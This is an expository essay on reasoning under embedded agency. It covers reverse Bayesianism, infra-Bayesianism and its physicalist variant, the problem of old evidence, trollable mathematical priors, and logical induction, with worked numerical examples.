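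Choosing what to check is harder. Every particular sequence of 100 tosses is very improbable, so improbability alone can't be a reason to reject a model. If Anna had counted heads, she would have found 50 and kept her model. A test detects only the kind of failure it was designed to detect, and it doesn't supply a replacement model. A statistician chooses tests and devises new models from outside the model being tested, but an embedded agent would have to do both with its own limited stock of tests and ideas.

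### Making room for a new theory

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the *problem of new theories*. If someone thinks of a hypothesis that wasn't in the space, its prior is zero or undefined, and conditioning can't give it a positive probability. A natural precaution is to reserve some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. The agent can then give a new theory part of that reserve.

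The agent can't condition on data until it gives the catch-all a likelihood, but "something else" doesn't predict any particular data. Suppose an agent considers the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 for heads, reserves 10% for the catch-all, and stipulates that the catch-all predicts heads half the time. If the true probability is 0.6, the catch-all does well at signalling that both listed values are wrong. After 100 tosses, the log odds in its favour against 0.8 average about 7, or about 1,000 to 1. But if the true probability is 0.75, the odds are about a million to one against the catch-all, even though "something else" is true, because the stipulated likelihood has turned the catch-all into an ordinary hypothesis that can be false.

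The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for changing the space itself. Their *reverse Bayesianism* (2013) requires that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between its old probabilities stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(E)}{P_{\text{new}}(F)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(E)}{P_{\text{old}}(F)}$$

for all events $E$ and $F$ that the agent could already describe.

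Suppose Ben hears scratching in his attic and gives mice a probability of 0.6 and a loose pipe 0.4. A neighbour mentions bats, which hadn't occurred to Ben. If he gives bats 0.2, then under the rule he lowers mice to 0.48 and the pipe to 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3:2. If he later rules out bats, ordinary conditioning returns him to 0.6 and 0.4, so becoming aware of bats is like conditioning in reverse. The rule doesn't determine how much probability bats should get.

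Keeping every ratio fixed is sometimes impossible. In an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is either Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord. Suppose each has probability 0.5, so "a tenant is singing" also has 0.5. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If you give 0.2 to this person being the singer and keep Bob and the landlord equal, each of them gets 0.4, but "a tenant is singing" now has 0.6 and is no longer as probable as "the landlord is singing". To preserve both ratios, you would have to give the new tenant zero.

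A defender can restrict the rule to the old possibilities, rather than the sentences used to describe them. Before the discovery, "a tenant is singing" picked out only the case in which Bob sings, and afterwards it picks out a larger set. Under the restricted rule, the ratio of the probability that Bob is singing to the probability that the landlord is singing should stay fixed, but the ratio for the sentence about tenants may change.

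Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson give a counterexample that holds even under this restriction. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This suggestion should make an affair seem less probable relative to their being just friends, although you had already considered both possibilities.

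Suppose that before the sighting you gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95. You thought you would see such a visit with probability 0.2 if they were having an affair and 0.001 if they were friends, so afterwards the odds were about 10:1 in favour of an affair. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that friends would be planning a party at this time of year, and that a party would make the visit as probable as an affair would. The probability of the visit given friendship rises to about 0.021, and the odds become about 2:1 in favour of friendship.

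In this case, you could save the rule by applying it to the beliefs you held before the sighting. The ratio of 0.05 to 0.95 stays the same, and you condition on the sighting again with better likelihoods. But you must then remember the evidence as well as your conclusions from it, and work out again what each piece supports. Steele and Stefánsson give another example. A person wondering whether a film is a thriller or a comedy thinks for the first time about how difficult its language will be. This person expects the cinema's owner to prefer simple language and associates simple language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more probable. To apply the same repair here, an agent would have to reconsider everything it knew about the owner.

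Telling someone about a new possibility may inform them as well as expand their awareness, which is partly why Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, reject reverse Bayesianism. The person who mentions the party, for example, may have received an invitation. *Unforeseen Evidence* handles such cases with a more general rule that combines expanding the space with ordinary conditioning. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the conditioning has no effect. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) warns that if an opponent chooses what to reveal, mechanically expanding one's beliefs may conflict with the opponent's incentives. The agent therefore needs to consider why it received the message, as in the Monty Hall problem.

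Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to agents that expect to become aware of new outcomes. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers new objects instead. For instance, a naturalist who keeps finding unfamiliar beetles has good reason to expect another, but this doesn't give them a hypothesis about what it will look like. The agent can prepare for novelty, but it still has to invent the new theory itself.

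### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism reduces the need for complete theories. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, started publishing it in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They argue that an agent can't fully describe a world that contains it, but can still learn some of the world's properties. Their standard example is the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0". It specifies the even-numbered bits exactly and places no constraint on the odd ones, not even that they behave like fair coin tosses.

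Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are all 0. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Philosophers and economists call such a set a *credal set*, and uncertainty about which member is right *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members.

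A Bayesian would instead have to choose some distribution for the odd bits, and a bad choice can spoil its beliefs about the even ones. Suppose the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are always 1. One hypothesis predicts the even bits perfectly but gives each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1. Another gives each even bit an 80% chance of being 0 and each odd bit a 90% chance of being 1. Each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis, entirely because of the odd bit, and 0.72 under the second. If the two have equal prior probability, then after 20 pairs the agent favours the second by about 1,500 to 1, so it gives the next even bit only about an 80% chance of being 0.

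Kosoy discusses this kind of failure in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Filan asks why one couldn't average over the set of distributions. Kosoy answers that any average is itself a single distribution, so the agent gets guarantees only for environments that match its prior. With a set, the guarantee holds as long as the set contains the true distribution.

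To use a set, the agent evaluates each action by its worst expected result:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

Here $\Psi$ is the set and $f$ is the reward. Suppose the hypothesis is that all even-numbered bits are 0, and someone offers the agent even-money bets of \$1 on individual bits. Betting on 0 at an even place wins \$1 under every distribution in the set. Any bet at an odd place loses \$1 under some distribution, so the agent declines it. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary force that picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

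Judging actions only by their worst case can be too pessimistic. If the set included a world in which a meteor destroys everything whatever the agent does, every action would have the same worst case and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by also allowing ordinary probabilities over whole sets. If the agent gives 0.9 to "even bits are 0" and 0.1 to "anything can happen", the bet on an even bit is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ dollars, so the agent takes it. How cautious the agent is then depends on how someone divided the possibilities into sets, which the theory does not specify.

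### Keeping a plan after new evidence

Worst-case reasoning causes trouble when the agent learns something, because an observation can change which case is worst. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with an agent that sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

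If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. Assuming the agent will do that, its expected rewards before the toss depend on its answer to heads:

| Answer if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only the rewards it can still get, saying "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

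In Kosoy and Appel's solution, the agent remembers what the other branch would have contributed. The tails branch was worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ in COPY and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS. The agent multiplies each reward it can still get by 0.5, the probability of heads, and adds the matching constant. This gives the same numbers as the table, and the agent says "tails". After an observation, each member of the set consists of a measure $m$, whose total may be less than one, and a constant $b$, and its value is $m(f) + b$. Kosoy acknowledges in the interview that a paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contained an equivalent rule in different mathematical terms.

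In ordinary conditioning, updated probabilities depend only on the prior and the evidence, but the constant $b$ in this repair also depends on what the agent values and what it would have done if the coin had landed tails. Beliefs and goals are therefore no longer separate, and the agent has to keep track of branches that can no longer happen. This is a heavy burden for a small agent, and it resembles the plan for an entire life that Savage thought ridiculous.

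Worst-case reasoning is also useful in problems where something predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box that contains \$1,000. A reliable predictor has put \$1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Kosoy and Appel include one environment for each prediction and add a rule that the agent gets an infinite reward, "Nirvana", if its action contradicts the prediction. Murphy never chooses an environment that leads to Nirvana. The worst case is therefore \$1 million for taking only the closed box and \$1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes only the closed box. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend as an introduction, covers several such problems and claims that the theory gives optimal answers where causal and evidential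 decision theory fail.

### Guarantees for an agent that acts

The log-loss guarantee covers predictions, but an agent also needs some assurance about its rewards. Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove bounds for agents that use set-valued models in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. A model $M$ gives, for each action $a$, a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over what may happen. The model is true if the environment always stays within these sets, where it may do anything, including change its behaviour in response to the agent's earlier actions.

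Appel and Kosoy measure the agent's *regret* against the best reward that the model guarantees:

$$\text{regret} = T \cdot \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}].$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds. They consider the largest regret that any environment consistent with the model could cause.

One of their examples is a household robot whose own movements follow fixed probabilities but whose owners are harder to predict. Suppose it can carry dishes through an empty room, with a 70% chance of success, or through the kitchen, where the chance is between 20% and 95% depending on what people do. The highest chance the model guarantees is 70%, so a robot that always uses the empty room has no regret, even if people always step aside and the kitchen route would have succeeded 95% of the time. The standard becomes stricter if the agent has another true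 model, such as "people in the kitchen step aside at least nine times in ten", because an agent with low regret against every true model must do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

A more familiar standard compares the agent with the best fixed behaviour in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because an earlier theorem shows that, for some problems of this kind, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with episode length.

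For tasks with $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that regret grows at most as fast as $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The previous bound was $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on total regret grows 10-fold and the old one about 22-fold, so the new bound on average regret per episode approaches zero faster. They also improve an earlier bound for *linear bandits*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action whose results depend linearly on unknown quantities. The new bound is proportional to the dimension of the class of models rather than to its square.

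These theorems bound how much experience the agent needs but not how much computation, which must also be limited for an agent smaller than its world. The algorithm for episodic tasks isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

### Which programs does the universe run?

The agents in these theorems still have fixed inputs and outputs. Kosoy and Appel tried to remove this boundary between agent and environment in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), a theory of naturalized induction. They object that the boundary makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. For AIXI, "the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is only slightly longer than "the laws of physics stay the same", because "every pixel is black" has a short description in terms of percepts. In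 terms of particles and fields, the camera is complicated, so a law of physics that depended on it would be very contrived.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe without reference to the agent's percepts. It is a set of joint beliefs about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The beliefs must connect the two. For example, if a computer is running a program, the number on its screen should match the program's output.

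The *bridge transform* uses this connection to work out which programs the universe is running. The idea is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a faulty screen shows the output with probability 0.8 and is otherwise blank. The two possible outputs lead to different distributions over what the screen shows, but these overlap in the blank cases, which have probability 0.2. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the universe is not running the program is then at most 0.2. In general it is at most

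$$1 - d_{TV}(\phi_0, \phi_1),$$

where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs. The distance $d_{TV}$ is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the screen always shows 0, whatever the program would output, it gives no evidence that anything is running the program.

An agent that knows its own source code can use it to find itself in the universe a hypothesis describes. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that may see a red room and then raise its left or right hand. If the state of the universe depends on what the agent's program outputs when its input is a red room, then the universe runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent therefore needs no separate bridge hypothesis to link pixels to physics. If an anvil destroys the only computer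 that runs the program, nothing physical depends on the program's later outputs, so the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to expect further percepts.

Kosoy says that the transform needs sets because it *degenerates* with ordinary probabilities, so that more or less every program counts as running. To test whether a program might not be running, the transform changes the program's output while keeping the physical world the same, then checks whether the result still fits the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent gives the outputs 0 and 1 a probability of exactly 1/2 each. Changing every 0 to a 1 gives 1 a probability of one, which contradicts the agent's belief, so the program counts as running even if nothing in the world depends on its output. If the agent's set instead allows every probability from 0 to 1, the changed belief is still in the set. The agent can then distinguish not knowing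 the output from the world depending on it.

Ordinary probability also causes trouble when the agent considers its own actions. If its hypothesis exactly predicts what it will do, any other policy contradicts the prediction and leads to Nirvana, so almost every alternative looks perfect. Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour lets the agent consider its options without first assigning each a probability, so it doesn't have to divide by the probability of an action it knows it won't take.

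### An agent that can't want less

The bridge transform can show that the universe is running a program, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations, perhaps in structures too small for current physics to describe. The agent plans for the worst case, in which the program runs anyway, so it gains nothing by trying to prevent a program from running. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the agent's preferences must obey a *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more programs can never make things worse.

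Suppose an agent cares only about whether it experiences a red room and whether it experiences a green one. It may prefer red to green or green to red, but experiencing both must be at least as good as experiencing either alone, and nothing can be worse than experiencing neither. For a selfish agent, therefore, no outcome can be worse than death, and extra copies of itself can never do harm. By contrast, AIXI with negative rewards takes any action that is sure to kill it. For an agent that cares about others, no world can be worse than an empty one, however much suffering it contains.

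Most people would reject that, and Kosoy herself calls the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the formalism. They also suggest that a person who seems to prefer death to suffering may still partly believe that death isn't the end, in which case death would not count as the worst outcome. This is hard to accept as a general explanation, because one can wish that a stranger's suffering would stop without any view about an afterlife. Their last option is to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

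Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing the transform. The original transform keeps every possibility consistent with the agent's beliefs, including the possibility that many unseen programs are running. Ogren's "conservative" transform starts from the possibilities in which the physical world reveals as little as possible about what programs output. An agent can then conclude that a program isn't running and prefer that it not run.

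Learning more should only narrow down what an agent thinks is possible. This held under the original transform, but under the new one, learning more can add a possibility that the agent had ruled out. In Ogren's counterexample, the world has only one physical state and a computation has two possible outputs. An agent that knows nothing about how the computation and the physical state are connected becomes certain that nothing in the world depends on the output. If it then learns that the output is the first one, it becomes certain that the universe is performing the computation. The original transform included that possibility from the start.

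Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has yet proved regret bounds for physicalist agents, and he notes that formal guarantees need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. Kosoy and Appel likewise evaluate a policy only on histories in which the agent would really have taken the actions it remembers and its computer gives correct answers. A magnet near the agent's circuits could violate either condition. The agent therefore still has to trust the records it reasons from, even though its hypotheses no longer assume a boundary between agent and environment.

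### Realizability one level up

Appel and Kosoy's infra-Bayesian regret bounds also require at least one of the agent's set-valued models to be true. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 introduction summarises the corresponding result for prediction: given a fixed countable list of properties, the agent's predictions converge to those on the list that hold. These guarantees still depend on realizability, but the agent's hypotheses need to include only a true property of the world instead of a complete description of it.

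That claim is much easier to satisfy, because an agent can always include the hypothesis "anything can happen", which is true in every world. It is true even in the environment that always outputs the bit a Bayesian considers less probable. If the environment does this only at the odd places and always outputs 0 at the even ones, the agent can also have a true hypothesis that is useful, namely that every even bit is 0. The argument that every computable Bayesian must be misspecified therefore doesn't rule out a true and useful infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

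But the hypothesis that "anything can happen" guarantees nothing useful. The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the agent's true hypotheses rule out. Suppose the odd bits are the binary digits of π, and the agent's only hypothesis is that the even bits are 0. It will decline every bet on an odd bit, and by Appel and Kosoy's definition it will have no regret. To win those bets, it needs a hypothesis about the odd bits, so it faces the problem of new theories again. It may still lose less than a Bayesian with a false hypothesis, because it hasn't assumed odds it doesn't know.

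An agent's hypothesis can also be too strong. If one even bit in a million is a 1, then "the even bits are 0" is false, and its guarantee no longer applies. "At least 99.9% of the even bits are 0" would still be true, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. A wider set is more likely to contain the truth but gives a weaker guarantee, and someone has to choose how wide to make it before knowing how the world will behave.

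## Not knowing the consequences of one's own beliefs

An agent can have a true hypothesis and still learn nothing from it if it can't work out what the hypothesis predicts. Bayes' rule takes each likelihood $P(e \mid h)$ as given and leaves out the work of calculating it.

Suppose a lamp is on at step $n$ if the digit of π at position $10^{100}+n$ is odd, and off if it is even. Emmy considers two hypotheses, that the lamp follows this rule and that a fair coin controls it. A logically omniscient agent would know the digits, so each observation would double its odds in favour of the π hypothesis. After 100 steps, the odds would have grown by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Emmy can't calculate these digits, so the best she can do is treat each as equally likely to be odd or even. Both hypotheses then give every observation a probability of 1/2, so her odds never change.

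*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) separates this kind of uncertainty from the ordinary kind. Emmy has to look at a coin to learn how it landed, but she could work out the 87,653rd digit of π by reasoning alone. Standard probability theory doesn't allow her to be uncertain about the digit, because it requires that $P(A) \le P(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and Emmy must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

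The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed relaxing the rule until the agent has proved that $A$ implies $B$. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rule doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before there is a proof.

Hacking also wanted to weaken the Dutch book argument. Ellery Eells explained in 1990 that the argument is too demanding because a bookmaker can exploit Alice by knowing a logical fact that she doesn't. For example, she might be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays \$1 if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit is then certain to gain 50 cents. She can rule out every such loss only if she is logically omniscient.

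### Old evidence

Clark Glymour showed in 1980 that omniscience also causes trouble for the Bayesian account of science. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, explains the extra shift, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory. But they were already certain of the shift. If $T$ is the theory, $E$ is the shift and $P(E) = 1$, then

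$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(T \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} = P(T),$$

so conditioning on $E$ gives the theory no support. This is the *problem of old evidence*. An ideal Bayesian never faces it, because it has every theory in its hypothesis space from the start and would have given Einstein's theory credit as soon as astronomers measured the shift. People have to think of a theory and then work out what it predicts.

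Daniel Garber, who also criticised Field's rule for repeated glances, suggested in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help here. On his account, what physicists learned in 1915 was that the theory entails the shift. Call this fact $L$. With invented numbers, suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.2 and thinks that $L$ has probability 0.5 if the theory is true, but only 0.05 if it is false, since a false theory would rarely give exactly the right orbit. On learning $L$, the physicist raises the probability of the theory to

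$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.71.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues report that Eells found flaws in Garber's arguments, but the basic idea is natural. The agent is uncertain about logical facts and conditions on each one as it finds a proof. This works in the example because someone has chosen sensible probabilities for a single logical fact. But an agent that reasons about all of arithmetic needs a prior over infinitely many such facts.

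### Why no computable prior fits arithmetic

A prior that is coherent with arithmetic must give probability 1 to every sentence the axioms prove and 0 to every sentence they refute. No computer program can calculate such a prior. If one could, another program could sort provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether each sentence's probability is above 1/2, and the following argument shows that no program can do this.

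Let $S$ be a program that always halts and is supposed to answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. It can give either answer to other sentences. We can write a program $Q$ that runs $S$ on the sentence "$Q$ prints 1", then prints 0 if $S$ answers "yes" and 1 if $S$ answers "no". Since $Q$ halts, one can prove what it prints by following its steps, so $S$ has wrongly answered "yes" to a refutable sentence or "no" to a provable one.

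The same holds for any consistent theory that has computable axioms and can describe how programs run. Demski and Garrabrant connect this to realizability. A computable prior over mathematics can't contain any hypothesis that is correct about everything the axioms imply. As the agent conditions on more theorems, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of getting closer to the truth.

### Steering an agent with true theorems

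Demski demonstrates this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, crediting the simplest version of the proof mainly to Garrabrant. Suppose an agent gives a sentence $A$ probability 1/2. Let $B$ be a theorem that the agent hasn't yet recognised as one, with $P(B \mid A) = 1/2$. Someone shows the agent a proof that $A$ implies $B$. The proof is correct, because anything implies a theorem.

The implication is true in every case where $A$ is false, so all of the probability of "not $A$" survives. Where $A$ is true, only the half in which $B$ is also true survives. The new probability of $A$ is therefore

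$$P(A \mid A \to B) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/2} = \frac13.$$

The odds of $A$ have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2, although the proof gives no real reason to doubt $A$. Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, which may reduce someone's belief in the axiom of choice. (The axiom implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size.)

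A manipulator can keep repeating the trick because there is always another suitable theorem, meaning one whose probability given $A$ is at most 1/2. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given $A$, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, and a program could use the agent's probabilities to sort theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. Two such proofs lower the probability of $A$ to at most 1/5, three to at most 1/9, and ten to at most 1/1,025. To raise it again, the manipulator proves that "not $A$" implies theorems whose probability given "not $A$" is at most 1/2. The manipulator can drive the probability of $A$ up and down forever while showing the agent only correct proofs. The argument requires only that the prior is computable, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and gives no theorem probability zero.

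The problem matters even to someone who cares only about sentences that will eventually be proved or refuted, because the method works on those too. Until such a sentence is settled, the agent can be almost certain of something false. The manipulator does not have to be very powerful either. In a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski notes that each proof does not have to halve the odds. About 690 proofs that each lower the odds by 1% have the same effect as ten that halve them.

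Demski is more worried that agents might mislead themselves by looking for proofs in a bad order. As a partial remedy, a reader of his post suggests that whenever the agent proves that $A$ implies $B$, it should also prove that "not $A$" implies $B$. If $B$ was equally likely whether or not $A$ is true, the second proof restores the odds of $A$ to 1:1. An agent that followed this rule might avoid large swings, but its reason for following the rule would have to come from something other than conditioning.

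### A prior over what gets proved next

Someone at MIRI told Demski that the agent's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. When someone shows you balls from a ball pit, the colours are good evidence about the whole pit if the person picked the balls at random, but not if the person looked for red ones. The contestant in the Monty Hall problem makes the same mistake.

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that includes the source of the theorems. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how it is built from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every sentence some positive probability. The agent assumes that nature draws sentences from $\mu$ one at a time and announces each one unless it contradicts earlier announcements under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of $A$ is the probability that $A$ appears somewhere in the endless sequence of announcements. When the agent sees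 a proof of a sentence, it conditions on that sentence being the next one announced.

Suppose nature has just announced "$A$ implies $B$", and the only sentences left to draw are $A$, "not $A$", $B$ and "not $B$", all equally likely. $A$ is true if nature draws it next, which has probability 1/4, or if nature draws $B$ next and then $A$ before "not $A$", which has probability 1/8. If nature draws "not $B$" next, $A$ must be false. The probability that $A$ is true is therefore 3/8.

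Until the proofs settle $A$, its probability stays between $\mu(A)$ and $1 - \mu(\text{not } A)$, because nature could still announce either $A$ or its negation next. The agent's probabilities also converge to a limit that depends only on which sentences it eventually sees proved, not on their order. If it sees proofs of all the theorems, the limit is fully coherent. A program can calculate the probabilities at each stage to any desired accuracy.

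Conditioning on theorems is therefore not hopeless if the agent also has beliefs about how it comes to learn them, but most sentences get only weak protection from manipulation. Since the values of $\mu$ add up to 1, at most 1,000 sentences can have a lower limit of 0.001 or more. For the rest, the bounds still allow a manipulator to push the probability very close to zero. The bounds also don't ensure that the agent's probabilities are sensible before it sees a proof. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's 2018 cartoon version of the result, still calls logical induction the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty.

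### Prices instead of a prior

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops the requirement that the agent condition on a prior. It treats the agent's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true. Each day, a separate, slow *deductive process* publishes more theorems, and the agent posts new prices at which it must buy or sell.

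A *trader* is a strategy for betting against these prices. It specifies how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell each day, based on all the prices so far. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$. It *exploits* the agent if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. A gain or loss is possible if the share values that produce it are logically consistent with the theorems published so far. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

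For example, an agent that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents fails this test. A trader buys one share a day, and on day 10 the deductive process publishes a proof. The trader has risked at most \$5, and each share it has bought or will buy is now worth \$1. By day 100 it has gained \$50, and it keeps gaining 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that no one will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "$A$ or $B$" but neither $A$ nor $B$ on its own. If the agent prices $A$ at 20 cents and $B$ at 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for \$5. At least one of the sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least \$10.

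This criterion weakens the demand that no one can make a Dutch book against the agent. The agent has to be safe only from traders that can find their bets with limited computing power, so it doesn't have to be logically omniscient. Demski's defence of radical probabilism relies on the same standard.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by describing one. It sets prices by predicting what traders will do. Suppose there is only one sentence to bet on, and one trader buys $10(0.7 - p)$ shares at price $p$, selling if that number is negative. A second trader does the same with $20(0.4 - p)$. At a price of 50 cents, the first buys two shares and the second sells two, so together they neither gain nor lose, whether or not the sentence is true.

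With many sentences, the algorithm looks for prices that satisfy

$$p = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p + \text{net demand at these prices})\bigr)$$

for each sentence. If traders still want to buy a share on balance, its price must already be \$1, so they can't gain from it. If they want to sell on balance, its price must be zero. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that such prices exist if demand changes continuously with price. The algorithm finds them approximately, and keeps the errors small enough for the traders' total gain to stay bounded.

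Two more parts of the algorithm let it handle infinitely many traders. One gives each trader a budget and scales back any bets that might lose more than that. The other combines the traders into a single "trading firm" and takes more of them into account each day. By design, the firm could exploit the prices if any efficient trader could. The algorithm sets prices that the firm can't exploit, so no efficient trader can either.

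Traders resemble a Bayesian's hypotheses, because traders that bet well can afford larger bets and so have more influence on prices. But a trader can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to everything the agent might observe. The agent can therefore give a trader credit without working out the consequences of a complete theory. For example, if a certain program never prints a number above 2, a trader can profit by betting on that pattern alone.

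Traders must respond to prices gradually because some sentences refer to their own price. One example is "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy it. Otherwise, it is false and everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would balance the market. When they switch gradually, some price very close to 50 cents balances it. With one such sentence for each day, the price on day $n$ approaches 50 cents, or 80 cents if the sentences use that threshold instead. It gets so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of the threshold it will fall on.

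### What logical inductors learn

The proofs of most theorems about logical inductors show that if the prices lacked a certain good property, some efficient trader could exploit them. The table gives simplified versions of these traders, with examples of the prices they would exploit.

| Property | How a trader could profit without it |
|---|---|
| The price of each sentence converges | Buy a share whenever the price falls below 40 cents and sell it whenever the price rises above 60 |
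| In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at \$1 | Once a theorem has a published proof, buy a share every day at 90 cents |
| If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches \$1 | Buy whenever that price is below 90 cents, and wait for the proof before buying again |
| If exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices come to add up to \$1 | Buy one share of each when the total is 90 cents, or sell one of each when it is \$1.10 |

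The third property means that a logical inductor learns faster than the deductive process can prove things. Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input but takes twice as long on each input as on the one before, and no one can prove the general pattern. Proving that it prints one of these numbers for input 50 may require running it for $2^{50}$ steps. Once $n$ is large enough, a logical inductor prices the claim about input $n$ close to \$1 by day $n$, long before the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

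If an agent can find no pattern, the best it can do is use frequencies. An example is the series of sentences "the digit of π at position $f(n)$ is a 7", where $f$ grows so fast that the digits soon become impossible to calculate in practice. If a tenth of these digits are 7s and no efficient method can predict which ones, the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share of each sentence, receiving 15 cents each time and paying out \$1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could buy instead. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of its sentence moves to zero or \$1.

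Logical inductors are also calibrated if the proportion of true sentences converges. Among sentences from an efficiently generated list to which an inductor gives a probability of about 80%, the proportion that are true then approaches 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues show why this condition matters with an example in which sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if a particular distant digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. An agent that can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But if the sentences in the block of 1,000 are true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, so the agent will look badly calibrated even though it couldn't have done better.

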